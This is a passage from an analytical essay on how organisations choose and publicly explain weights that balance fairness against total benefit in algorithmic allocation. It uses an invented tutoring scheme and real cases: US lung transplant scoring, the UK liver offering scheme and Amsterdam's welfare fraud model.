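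Another method combines rankings, so nobody has to state a weight. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) used it in *WeBuildAI*, a year-long project with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food to organisations that distribute it. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves driving, but sending it where need is greatest may be fairer. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a computer model of how they would choose. For every donation, each model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher it is ranked. With three options, first place could earn two points and second place one. In the tutoring example, 60/40 would get 115 points, and neither other split could get more than 105.

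When Lee and colleagues tested the combined system on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had and was no less efficient. The dispatchers' decisions had therefore been below the frontier. Participants were confident that their models represented their views, and they considered the combined system fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how managers made decisions. However, the researchers warn that the way people build a model may influence the beliefs it records. The combined system also has no single λ that the organisation could publish.

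The Borda rule does not specify how many votes each group should have. If the organisation gives every participant one vote, the group with the most participants has the most influence. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes the rule as one way to govern AI systems assembled from many people's models, and notes that developers could also weight votes by contribution. Weighting by contribution might suit a joint venture, but in a public service it would favour whoever has the time and skill to contribute.

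### Does popularity justify a weight?

One reason to ask people is that no one else is better qualified to answer. An economist can calculate how many graduates a split would add, but has no special knowledge of how many a city should give up for equal places. Lee and colleagues hold that no balance between efficiency and fairness is fundamentally right, and that participation makes a policy more legitimate. Participation can also prevent expensive failures. Lee and colleagues describe how Boston abandoned software for setting school start times, meant to reduce racial disparities, after residents objected that it ignored things that mattered to them. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021) likewise describes greater support from those involved as an advantage of basing policy on their views instead of on an objective that designers choose.

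But a majority can support an unjust weight. Group fairness often protects people who are outnumbered, and a vote lets everybody else decide how much protection they deserve. Harsanyi thought that preferences based on hostility should not count towards social welfare. In the 1970s the philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further and objected to counting any "external" preference, meaning a preference about what other people should get. The San Diego respondents who maximised enrolments of English speakers at the expense of the total illustrate his concern. However, his objection would also exclude respondents who wanted more Spanish speakers enrolled, since nearly all the respondents were deciding about strangers. It is better to treat respondents to such surveys as judges of what is fair. Their reasons then matter as well as their number, and a city can discount an answer that rests on a mistake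 or a prejudice.

A vote also covers only the options that somebody put on the ballot. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) uses the example of assigning pupils to schools to argue that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. Residents asked to divide 100 tutoring places cannot reply that there should be 130. With 130 places, the greatest total would come from giving 85 to A and 45 to B, so each group would get 15 more than at 70/30. Some residents might well prefer this to any other use of the public money, but they could propose it only in an open discussion.

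Discussion takes time, and *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of repeated consultations that change nothing. Officials may also be able to get the answer they want by choosing which question to ask. The San Diego respondents supported compromise when they chose between budgets but opposed it when they chose between individuals, so an official could have cited either result as what the public wanted. A city that cites a survey to justify its choice should therefore publish the question, the options and what would be lost under each option, along with the answer.

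Even when a majority truly favors a weight, most people may still not accept the system that uses it. Before asking participants about any trade-off, Bosri and colleagues asked whether they would accept an AI assessment. In all four scenarios, fewer than half said they would.

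## Explaining the chosen weight to people who are not experts

A city that has settled on a 60/40 split of its tutoring places has to explain the choice to pupils who have never heard of a penalty weight. Whatever the law requires, pupils can judge the choice only if they know what the city was trying to achieve and which groups it compared. They also need to know which split it chose, which ones it rejected, and how each would have affected people. A pupil who disagrees will want to know who decided, why, and how to object.

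They can't learn any of this from "λ = 0.05". It doesn't show which group the penalty favours or what the 0.05 measures, and the same policy would have a different λ in other units. A percentage is easier to read but hardly more useful. Suppose the city announced that its decision was "70% benefit, 30% fairness". These weights would lead to a split of about 66/34 if the city had scored each aim as a share of its range on the frontier (2 graduates and 40 places), but 50/50 if it had simply counted graduates and places. Some readers would also take the announcement to mean that group A gets 70 places and group B gets 30.

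### A notice for the tutoring scheme

A better pattern comes from robotics. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) explains the route choices of a robot that crosses a building and has to balance travel time, collisions and intrusion into people's rooms. The planning software weights these aims, but the explanation leaves the weights out. It describes an alternative route, how much better that route would be on some aims and how much worse on others, and which difference mattered more. For example, the robot might reject a route that is five minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. For the tutoring places, the same pattern gives a notice like this one.

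> **How the city divided this year's 100 tutoring places**
>
> We gave 60 places to group A and 40 to group B, which are equally large. We wanted tutoring to help as many more pupils as possible to graduate, and we also wanted the groups to have similar numbers of places. We expect about 79 more pupils to graduate than without tutoring. Giving 70 places to group A and 30 to group B would have produced about half a graduate more, or one more every two years, but we decided that this was not worth ten fewer places for group B. Giving each group 50 places would have produced about 1.5 fewer graduates than our choice, or three fewer every two years, and we decided that ten more places for group B were not worth this loss. Within each group, we chose the pupils whom we expect tutoring to help most. A pupil in group A needed a larger expected benefit to get a place than a pupil in group B. These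 figures are estimates, and our choice could produce 2.5 fewer graduates than the 70/30 division if tutoring helps group B less than we think, or 1.5 more if it helps group B more. The city council chose this division by nine votes to six and will vote again next year, after we publish how many pupils graduated. If you think we made a mistake in your case, or that the division is wrong, you can write to the schools office by 30 June, and someone who took no part in the decision will reply.

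The city will be most tempted to leave out the sentence about the larger expected benefit. Under the 60/40 split, a pupil in group A whose chance of graduating would rise by 0.68 doesn't get a place, while a pupil in group B whose chance would rise by 0.62 does. If the notice gave only the totals, the people with the strongest reason to complain wouldn't learn this from it.

The city could instead publish the welfare weight that leads to the same split: "We counted each additional graduate in group B as 1.17 graduates in group A." This is shorter and shows which group the city favoured. But readers might expect group B to get 17% more places than it would have had otherwise, when its places rise by a third, from 30 to 40. They also can't tell how many graduates the city gave up. The weight is easier to understand and judge when it is given in whole numbers of people. Since 1.17 is about seven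 sixths, the city was willing to lose seven graduates in group A to gain six in group B.

The weight is still worth publishing in a technical note, with its units, because the notice doesn't show what the city would do if the facts changed. In the earlier example, the city could have published the same notice in the first year whether it used a limit of 20 places, a λ of 0.05 or a welfare weight of 1.17. If tutoring then turns out to help group B less, the limit keeps the split at 60/40, the λ moves it to 80/20, and the welfare weight moves it to about 82/18.

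### Why the goals should be public

Some systems are so complex that nobody can follow how they reach a prediction. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, argue that the people affected are still entitled to know the purpose of such a system and how well it achieves that purpose.

They contrast this with explanations that tell a person what would have changed the decision. A bank might tell a refused applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been higher. That may help the applicant, but it doesn't explain why the bank judges people by income or show how errors and benefits are distributed between groups. Such explanations can also mislead. The city could truthfully tell some refused pupils in group A that they would have got a place if they had been in group B. If the city doesn't also explain the policy behind this, it sounds like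 plain discrimination.

Loi and colleagues want organisations to publish their goals, how they translated those goals into mathematics, how well the system performs, and proof that they apply the same rules to everyone. Their example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor might disclose that it treats letting in one terrorist as being as bad as turning away one innocent fan. Anyone can object to that, and security experts surely would. A system that maximises accuracy also treats the two errors as equally bad, but few readers would notice this if the vendor reported only that it maximises accuracy.

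They also make the stronger claim that each individual decision is just, even when it rests on a wrong prediction, if the goals and the balance between them are justified and the organisation applies the system consistently. They base this on Rawls's idea that people's shares are just if they result from just institutions. An exception for one person would be unfair to everybody else in the same position. Their example is an imagined hospital that allocates a scarce treatment by lottery but gives it to the head physician's son without a draw.

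This gives a refused pupil a reason to care about the city's general policy as well as their own result. It doesn't help a pupil whose school record contains an error, because that pupil needs to know which details led to the refusal. Loi and colleagues accept that the two kinds of explanation serve different purposes, so a city should offer both.

### Values that nobody has stated

An organisation has to put its values into words before it can publish them. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) proposes six questions for doing this. Designers can answer them before building a system, and auditors can infer the answers from an existing decision rule. The table gives the answers for the tutoring city and for a bank that insists on full equal opportunity.

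| Question | The city's 60/40 split | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| What does the decision maker want? | More graduates | Profit |
| What counts as a benefit to decision subjects? | A tutoring place | An approved loan |
| Which groups matter? | A and B | Urban and rural applicants |
| Who within the groups has an equal claim? | Every pupil | Applicants who would repay |
| What is the fair pattern? | Equality | Equality |
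| How much is fairness worth? | 0.05 graduates for each place of difference | Whatever profit full equality costs |

Some of these answers might surprise the people who chose the rule. The city runs the scheme to produce graduates, but its fairness measure counts places. If it counted graduates, equality would mean giving group B 58 places instead of 50. The bank's rule gives people who would default no claim to equal treatment, though the bank may never have decided that they have none.

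Hertweck and colleagues apply the questions to the German credit data. In their example, the bank and representatives of its customers agree to compare women and men who would repay, and to aim for the highest possible benefit to whichever group benefits less. Most of the rules on the resulting frontier would lose the bank money. Hertweck and colleagues pick out a few of the profitable ones as sensible compromises, because the next step towards higher profit would gain the bank little and reduce fairness a lot. They admit that no theory guides this choice. They also warn that skipping a question is not neutral, because the organisation's system will embody some answer anyway. Their web tool, FairnessLab, shows people the consequences of different answers.

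Auditors can also estimate values from records of who received help. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) does this for a large anti-poverty programme in Mexico. After allowing for how much different households gained, it found that the programme's allocation put more weight on the welfare of poor and large families, and less on that of indigenous households. Officials or critics could check whether such weights match the programme's stated goals, then change the allocation if they don't. Rosenfeld and Xu suggest asking the same question about prediction systems.

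A low implied weight may be unintended, resulting for example from an eligibility rule that nobody tested on indigenous households. Some of the estimates are also rough, and the study could not precisely estimate the value the programme placed on preventing a missed school day or a day of illness.

### Text, counts, charts and labels

The model notice is a short text, but a city could also use a table, a chart, an interactive tool or a label. In any format, numbers of people are usually easier to follow than rates. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand risks better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%". If the city runs the scheme for four years with similar pupils, the totals are all whole numbers of people, which avoids awkward figures such as half a graduate.

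| Places for A / B | More graduates in A | More graduates in B | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 231 | 87 | 318 |
| 60 / 40 | 204 | 112 | 316 |
| 50 / 50 | 175 | 135 | 310 |

Unlike the notice, the table also shows that choosing 60/40 instead of 70/30 means two fewer graduates in total, with 27 fewer in group A and 25 more in group B.

Model cards document a model's uses, performance, biases and limitations. Developers write them mainly for other developers, and a study of cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that developers often fill in the training details but neglect the sections on evaluation and environmental impact. Bogucka and colleagues designed a card for a wider audience, covering a system's purpose, its benefits and risks, and where to report problems. They tested it on 235 people, including developers, compliance experts and members of the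 public. Each participant used either the card or a full report to write an email for or against a proposed AI system. People with the card worked faster and wrote better emails. This is good evidence for brevity, although a persuasive email doesn't show that its writer understood a trade-off. Bogucka and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people found short model cards easier to understand than long ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading them.

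Labels are even shorter. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people praised colour-coded AI labels as consumer-friendly but doubted that a label could cover complicated matters. One interviewee liked that the label's weights were adjustable, because a developer could show what they considered important. However, readers can't tell from a single grade how much of one aim the developer gave up for another. A label on the tutoring scheme would be more useful if it showed the three rows of the table instead of a green B+.

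### What readers understand

The most encouraging test of an interactive tool is in *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), which used the COMPAS data to build many models with different balances between reducing total errors and equalising errors across groups. At one threshold, reducing the difference between Black and white defendants from 158 errors to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651. People could explore the models with sliders and see the results as coloured dots in four boxes or as plain text.

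Yu and colleagues randomly assigned the 286 people in their analysis to the dots, the text or no tool. People answered 37% of the questions about trade-offs correctly without a tool, 56% with the dots and 66% with the text. The dots took more work to design than the text but did no better, as the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Only two of the six test questions concerned trade-offs, and even with the text, a third of the answers to them were wrong.

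The researchers used counts instead of rates because counts are easier to explain. This was safe because they had put equal numbers of Black and white defendants in the data. If the groups had differed in size, equal counts could have hidden a large inequality, since 20 mistakes among 1,000 people is an error rate of 2%, while 20 among 100 is 20%. A city with groups of unequal size should give the group sizes next to the counts.

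People also struggle to understand the fairness measures themselves. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, an early test of this, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) described demographic parity to 147 Americans as a rule for making decisions such as hiring. Participants answered an average of 6.2 out of nine questions correctly, but seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so they could have got many right by guessing. A second survey tested 349 people, each on one of four rules. After the researchers removed questions that didn't measure understanding reliably, the average score was 53%.

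The hardest rule to understand in the second survey was a version of equal opportunity stated in terms of qualified applicants who *don't* get a job offer. Scores for it were 11 percentage points lower than for demographic parity, after adjusting for education. Several participants couldn't see why an employer would turn down qualified people. The same rule can be stated positively, by requiring that the same share of qualified applicants in each group get offers. Saha and colleagues didn't test that wording, but it would be the natural one to try first.

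In a more recent study, people could identify a problem without understanding the measures that revealed it. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly a program suggests job vacancies to different groups. The researchers tested it on 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers, using invented data with known biases. Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic they had chosen. But the median score on a test of understanding was only 43% after using the dashboard, up from 40% before. Human-resources employees and job seekers did about equally well. Participants who spent longer on the task were better at finding the disadvantaged group, but those who understood more were not.

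This study is the most directly relevant to weights because its dashboard combines four fairness measures into one score, using weights that participants could change with sliders. Most of the marks in the test were for questions about this score. Fourteen participants named the slider page as the most helpful and eleven as the least helpful. One of the fourteen said changing the weights made it clearer how the score worked, while some of the eleven felt they had to adjust the weights before they understood the measures. A tool for the tutoring city should probably show the finished options first and offer a slider afterwards.

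Another study, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), appears to show that explanations can change people's decisions as well as their understanding. In the study, 48 Americans decided whether to grant parole to people described in altered COMPAS records. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with a computer's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the computer's supposed racial bias. When asked about the chart, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the group it harmed 60% of the time. They rated the system's usability at 65 out of 100 with the chart and 73 with recommendations alone.

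Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, but the average gap between participants' treatment of Black and white candidates fell by almost half. The number of decisions at each stage could explain this fall even if the chart had no effect. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart. When the 8 decisions cover four Black and four white candidates, a single decision changes the gap by 25 percentage points, so even an impartial person will often appear biased. The last column of the table gives the average gap for someone who decides every case by tossing a coin.

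| Condition | Decisions | Measured gap in parole denials (percentage points) | Gap from tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
| With recommendations | 16 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| With recommendations and chart | 32 | 14.4 | 14.0 |

Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions. However, the results match coin-tossing so closely that the experiment gives little reason to believe the chart made anyone fairer. The charts also came from a random-number generator, so they contained no real information about bias for participants to act on.

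No experiment appears to have tested whether people understand a published weight between fairness and total benefit. The closest is the robot study by Sukkerd and colleagues, which tested an explanation of a weighted decision. Participants judged whether the robot's plan was the best one for a given set of priorities, and the explanations significantly improved their judgements and their confidence. But a robot's route doesn't involve social groups or a history of disadvantage, and the explanations described the consequences of the weights instead of the weights themselves.

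The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give four groups of people different explanations, with one group seeing λ, another the welfare weight of 1.17, another the model notice and another the table of graduates. They would then ask everyone how many graduates the city gave up, which pupils lost places, and whether a resident who values each place of difference at a tenth of a graduate would have chosen something else. The correct answer to the last question is that this resident would have chosen 50/50. A fifth group could receive the notice together with a weight, to show whether the number adds anything.

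### Feeling informed

The studies above suggest that asking readers whether they found a notice clear does not reliably show whether they understood it, although many organisations would test a notice this way. Yu and colleagues asked participants how well they understood the trade-offs, and people without a tool rated themselves at about 5.3 out of 7. The tools greatly improved participants' answers but raised this rating only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. In the first survey by Saha and colleagues, people who felt confident tended to score higher, but in the larger second survey there was no relationship between confidence and score.

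Verheyden and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how well people felt they understood the dashboard and how well they scored. People felt they understood it if they were already familiar with graphs, statistics or fairness measures, and felt they didn't if it overwhelmed them. Seven people named a diagram of causes as the most helpful part of the dashboard, but two of them couldn't read it correctly. Five others said the diagram was hard to interpret, but they read it perfectly.

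Verheyden and colleagues therefore recommend that such tools ask short questions, such as whether a fairness score would go up or down if one group's results got worse, and show an explanation after a wrong answer. This seems sensible, but they also suggest giving more weight to the opinions of people who understand the measures when a group decides on a policy, which is riskier. In the second survey by Saha and colleagues, people with a university degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. Weighting opinions by comprehension would tend to reduce the influence of less educated people, who may be the most affected by the decisions. If many residents fail the test, the city should rewrite the notice before it gives their opinions less weight.

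### How an accurate notice can mislead

A city can accurately describe the same choice in very different ways. Supporters of the 60/40 split could say that it halves the difference between the groups and reduces the number of additional graduates by less than 1%. Opponents could say that it takes places from ten pupils in group A, each of whom would have gained at least as much as the pupil who replaced them. One remedy is to describe every option in the same units, with the gains and losses for both groups side by side. Vague labels such as "moderate inaccuracy", which Bosri and colleagues use for one of the options in their survey, cannot replace these numbers.

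The alternatives shown alongside the chosen split also affect how people see it. A 60/40 split looks like the natural compromise next to 70/30 and 50/50, but like the option for people who care least about group B next to 50/50 and the max-min split of 42/58. Sukkerd and colleagues use a rule to avoid hand-picked comparisons. For each aim, their software looks for an efficient plan that improves on the chosen one by a set amount on that aim. A city could adopt a similar rule before it knows the results, or let a critic add one option to the notice.

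Exact figures can give a false impression of certainty. The half a graduate in the notice is a difference between two estimates. Even if the estimates were perfect, the yearly number of additional graduates would typically be about four above or below the expected 79 by chance, so nobody could tell from one year's results whether a 70/30 split would have done better. The notice therefore gives rounded totals and a range, along with what the range depends on. The λ of 0.05 looks more exact than any of these figures, but the council probably chose the split first and an analyst calculated λ afterwards.

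Publishing a balance also doesn't make it a good one, though an organisation may treat publication as a justification. Loi and colleagues want organisations to expose their choices to criticism and revise them. They note that consistency alone proves little, since an employer could consistently reject everyone from certain addresses. People who learn about the balance may reasonably trust the system less. After using the tools built by Yu and colleagues, 22% of participants trusted the algorithm more and 25% trusted it less. One of them had concluded, correctly, that researchers could adjust the settings to get almost any result they wanted. A city therefore shouldn't judge its notice by whether it raises trust.

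A lack of complaints is also weak evidence of consent, because people may not have understood the rule. In the first survey by Saha and colleagues, people who disagreed with the fairness rule answered an average of 7.0 of the nine questions correctly, compared with 5.5 for people who agreed with it. The second survey found a much weaker relationship in the same direction. Before the city treats a lack of objections to the 60/40 notice as consent, it should ask a sample of readers which division would have produced more graduates and who would have lost places.

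## Organ allocation and welfare checks: weightings put before the public

The tutoring notice is invented, but transplant services in the United States and Britain publish the formulas they use to rank patients. Amsterdam also let outsiders examine a model for finding errors in welfare applications. People who studied these systems found effects that were not obvious from the published weights and aims.

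### How the American lung score works

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States. Its 2005 lung score replaced a system based on waiting time, as *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* recounts. Under that score, the network still sorted patients into categories and offered lungs to one category after another, according to *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, 2025). Since 9 March 2023, it has ranked all patients by a single score of up to 100 points.

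OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights and the ones that replaced them on 7 May 2026 after an emergency vote.

| What earns points | Weight from March 2023 (%) | Weight from May 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short expected survival without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Long expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type that few donors match | 5 | 4.72 |
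| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that few donors match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Joining the list before the age of 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Short distance between donor and transplant hospital | 10 | 15 |

The first row gives priority to the worse off, and the second is meant to increase total benefit. The points for blood type, antibodies and height compensate patients who can accept organs from few donors, and the distance points are meant to save time and money.

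Statistical models predict each patient's survival from details such as age, diagnosis, need for oxygen and how far the patient can walk in six minutes. If *s* is the share of the coming year that a patient can expect to survive without a transplant, the 2023 formula for adults was

waiting-list points = 25 × (25^(1 − s) − 1) ÷ 24.

A patient who can expect to survive the whole year gets no points, and one who would die at once gets 25. The curve is steep, so a patient who can expect to survive half the year gets only 4.2. Survival after the transplant earns 5 points for each expected year, up to five years.

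Patients with blood type O got 5 points, those with type B 2.2, those with type A 0.3 and those with type AB none. The antibody points also rose steeply. A patient whose antibodies ruled out half of all donors got about 0.5 of the 5 points, and one whose antibodies ruled out 90% got about 3.1.

### Who set the weights

The network's lung committee asked patients and professionals for their priorities, partly through paired comparisons of the kind used in the analytic hierarchy process. According to OPTN's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2020), the committee planned to compare the community's preferences and its own with the weights implied by the existing policy. This would show both groups where the policy differed from what they wanted.

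Valapour and colleagues report that several rounds of "revealed preference" analysis, which infers weights from choices, led to weights of 15% for the patient's biology and 20% for patient access (the points for children and for past donors). The committee wanted more evidence before dividing the rest among urgency, survival after transplant and distance, so the researchers simulated six weightings using patients who were on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. In the simulations, deaths on the list fell by 36% to 47%, according to Physician's Weekly, and fell most when distance counted for less and urgency for more.

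The public could comment on the proposal from 3 August to 30 September 2021, before the Board considered it that December (OPTN, 2021). Anyone could also use an online dashboard to change the weights, see how a list of patients would be reordered, and compare two patients (Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance, *Changes in Lung Allocation*, 2021).

The preference analysis informed the weights, but officials chose them. They raised the weight on patient access from the 20% the analysis had produced to 25% in the final policy.

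### What monitoring found

In the first year, the transplant rate rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting, according to *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution*, from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network. The rate at which patients died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 24 to 17. This 29% fall is substantial but smaller than the simulations had suggested. Comparing two periods also can't separate the effect of the score from other changes, such as a larger supply of donated lungs.

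Monitoring quickly exposed a mistake in the new rules. Patients with type O blood can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs suit everybody. The old rules gave priority to patients with the same blood type as the donor, but the new ones dropped this. Lyden recounts that the report on the first three months led the network to give type O patients more points. OPTN's *Board of Directors Meeting Summary* (2023) records the Board's approval of the correction, which took effect on 27 September 2023. By then, patients had spent six months under the faulty weights. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of the early evidence, finds that type O patients and those with many antibodies are still at a disadvantage.

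The new score also made lungs harder to place. Weiss and Weibel (2023), in *Lung Continuous Distribution Six Month Monitoring Report*, found that the median list position of the patient who accepted the lungs moved from 8th to 15th, and the number of transplant programmes that received an offer rose from 4 to 10. Each offer takes time, so staff trying to place an organ may be tempted to skip down the list. In October 2025 HRSA reported that such out-of-sequence allocation had risen since the score came into use.

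The Board told the lung committee to propose a remedy. According to minutes published by OPTN (2025), the whole committee was uncomfortable with changing the score because out-of-sequence allocation was already falling towards its earlier level. It voted nine to none, with three abstentions, that raising the weight on distance to 15% and adopting a new distance scale was the most responsible option *if* the Board had to act at once. The Board adopted both changes on 20 November 2025 by 30 votes to 2.

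### Two patients and one pair of lungs

Suppose a type O donor's lungs become available and suit two adults. The first has type O blood, waits at a hospital 800 nautical miles away, and can expect to survive 40% of the coming year without a transplant and 70% of the next five years with one. The second has type A blood, waits 50 miles away, and can expect to survive 90% of the year without a transplant and 80% of the five years with one. They have equal points for height and antibodies, and neither has donated an organ. Their remaining points are as follows.

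| Points for | Distant patient, 2023 rules | Nearby patient, 2023 rules | Distant patient, 2026 rules | Nearby patient, 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 6.1 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Survival after transplant | 17.5 | 20.0 | 16.5 | 18.9 |
| Blood type | 5.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Distance | 7.7 | 9.8 | 6.8 | 14.7 |
| Total | 36.3 | 30.5 | 33.8 | 34.3 |

The distant patient, who is much sicker and can accept fewer donors, gets the offer by 5.8 points under the 2023 rules, but the nearby patient gets it by about half a point under the 2026 rules.

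The extra five percentage points for distance explain only a small part of this, and the new distance scale explains the rest. If the network had raised the weight to 15% and kept the old scales, the distant patient would still have led by 4.3 points. Under the old scales, a hospital 1,000 miles from the donor still got 7.2 of the 10 points, because the scales spanned thousands of miles. Under the new one it gets 3.75 of 15. The difference between a hospital next door and one 1,000 miles away therefore roughly quadrupled, from 2.8 points to 11.25, although the official weight rose only by half.

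A component's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the difference between patients' scores on it. The 20% weight for children doesn't affect a comparison between two adults, because both get zero. Urgency and survival after transplant have had equal weights since March 2023, but on the steep urgency curve, moderately ill patients differ by only a few points, while the very sickest have a large lead. An organisation that wants people to understand its weights should also publish how many points typically separate, say, the tenth and ninetieth patients out of a hundred on each component.

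Neeraj Sinha, a critic of the new rules, used the same reasoning in a comment on OPTN's online notice, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. Sinha wants the old weights back or, failing that, all five points taken from children, whose priority over adults Sinha says would still be insurmountable at 15 points. That claim is slightly overstated, because an adult expected to survive only a tenth of the year would earn about 18 points for urgency. But it's quite possible that cutting the largest fairness component would change fewer decisions than cutting all the others slightly.

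### The argument over the new lung weights

Publishing the weights allowed patients and doctors to object in detail. Two directors of a lung transplant programme in Tampa, Florida, wrote that older people with scarred lungs already lose points for their shorter expected survival after a transplant, and would now lose offers from distant donors as well. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, joined the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation in opposing the greater weight on distance. The society fears that the change will widen geographic differences and harm patients with type O blood or many antibodies. Research on 3,917 candidates, reported by RT Magazine, found fewer effectively available donors in the western United States than in parts of the Midwest and South, so patients in the West may have more to lose from the change.

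The lung committee approved the new weights reluctantly and with conditions, though opponents often write that it unanimously rejected them. The evidence about deaths is not clear-cut. The committee's hurried modelling linked weights *above* 15% with more deaths on the waiting list. At 15%, the new scale avoided most of the harm to children and type O patients, although short patients remained vulnerable.

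The official notice lists every old and new weight, some to four decimal places. Its list of expected effects includes shorter journeys, simpler logistics and better compliance, but nothing about deaths or which patients will rank lower. Anyone with the formulas can calculate how a particular patient's score will change, but most patients would need someone to do it for them.

The new weights lapse after twelve months unless the Board adopts or replaces them. The public could comment from 20 May to 3 July 2026 (May minutes, OPTN, 2026). The Board's agenda for 20 August included no vote on the weights (OPTN, 2026).

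The network had planned to extend this kind of score to other organs, but HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the agency ordered a pause until the network had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. The August agenda shows that the Board was still preparing a rule on what counts as an organ offer, and it has no item on scores for other organs. Lungs therefore remain the only organs the network allocates this way.

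### British livers and the five-year horizon

The British liver score has no separate weight for fairness. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in 2018. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain that before then, each transplant centre received livers from its own geographic zone and usually gave them to the patients in greatest need. The researchers used the national registry to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated who would get livers if the service ranked patients by the first model, by the second, or by the difference between the two.

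The scheme uses the difference. A methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as

transplant benefit = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list.

The service recalculates the score for each donor, because a patient may do better with one liver than with another, and offers the liver to compatible patients in order, starting with the highest score. Most children and some patients with unusual conditions are outside the ranking. For everyone else, the ranking comes close to maximising total benefit with equal weights, where benefit means time alive in the next five years.

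The five-year limit greatly affects younger patients. In this invented example, both patients need a transplant, but the younger patient would probably live longer without one.

| Patient | Years alive within five, without / with transplant | Benefit over five years | Years alive within 25, without / with transplant | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 4.0 / 4.7 | 0.7 | 8 / 20 | 12 |
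| Aged 60 | 2.5 / 4.3 | 1.8 | 3 / 11 | 8 |

The older patient ranks first on five-year benefit and the younger one on 25-year benefit. The 30-year-old can expect to survive four of the five years without a transplant, so the five-year benefit cannot exceed one year, even if the new liver lasts another 50 years.

Doctors noticed this effect in practice. In 2023 the liver specialist Palak Trivedi told the *Financial Times* that patients under about 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Angelina Wang and colleagues made the five-year limit central to their criticism in *Does the UK's Liver Transplant Matching Algorithm Systematically Exclude Younger Patients?* (2024). The limit leaves out most of what a young person stands to gain from a transplant.

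There is also a serious case for the scheme. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, start from the finding that it redirected livers from younger to older patients, but also evened out death rates across ages and reduced short-term deaths on the waiting list. People can accept these figures and still disagree about fairness, because the scheme made allocation fairer if fairness means an equal risk of dying while waiting, but probably less fair if it means that everyone should have a chance to reach old age. Longer forecasts would also be less reliable, since they depend on patients who had their transplants decades ago, when treatment was different.

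The service updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 Month Monitoring Report*. The methods paper for the update kept the five-year definition. Better estimates can correct a wrong prediction about a young patient, but the score still doesn't count survival beyond five years.

The service publishes the formula, so researchers can change a patient's age, keep everything else the same and see how the score changes. But a patient who reads that livers go to the people who will benefit most would naturally assume that benefit is measured over a whole lifetime. The sentence "We count only the next five years, which tends to favour older patients" would have prevented this misunderstanding.

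### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam wanted a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications that probably contained errors or fraud, so that staff could investigate fewer people and find more real problems. The fullest account is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by *MIT Technology Review*, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and let them analyse its results.

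Engineers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 details about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, but not nationality, gender or age. In tests, the first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality more often than others.

The city decided that groups should bear the burden of wrongful investigations equally. This standard of fairness is close to equal opportunity, if not being investigated is the favourable decision and people with correct applications qualify for it. The standard suits the purpose because a wrongful investigation intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong and may delay money they need for rent.

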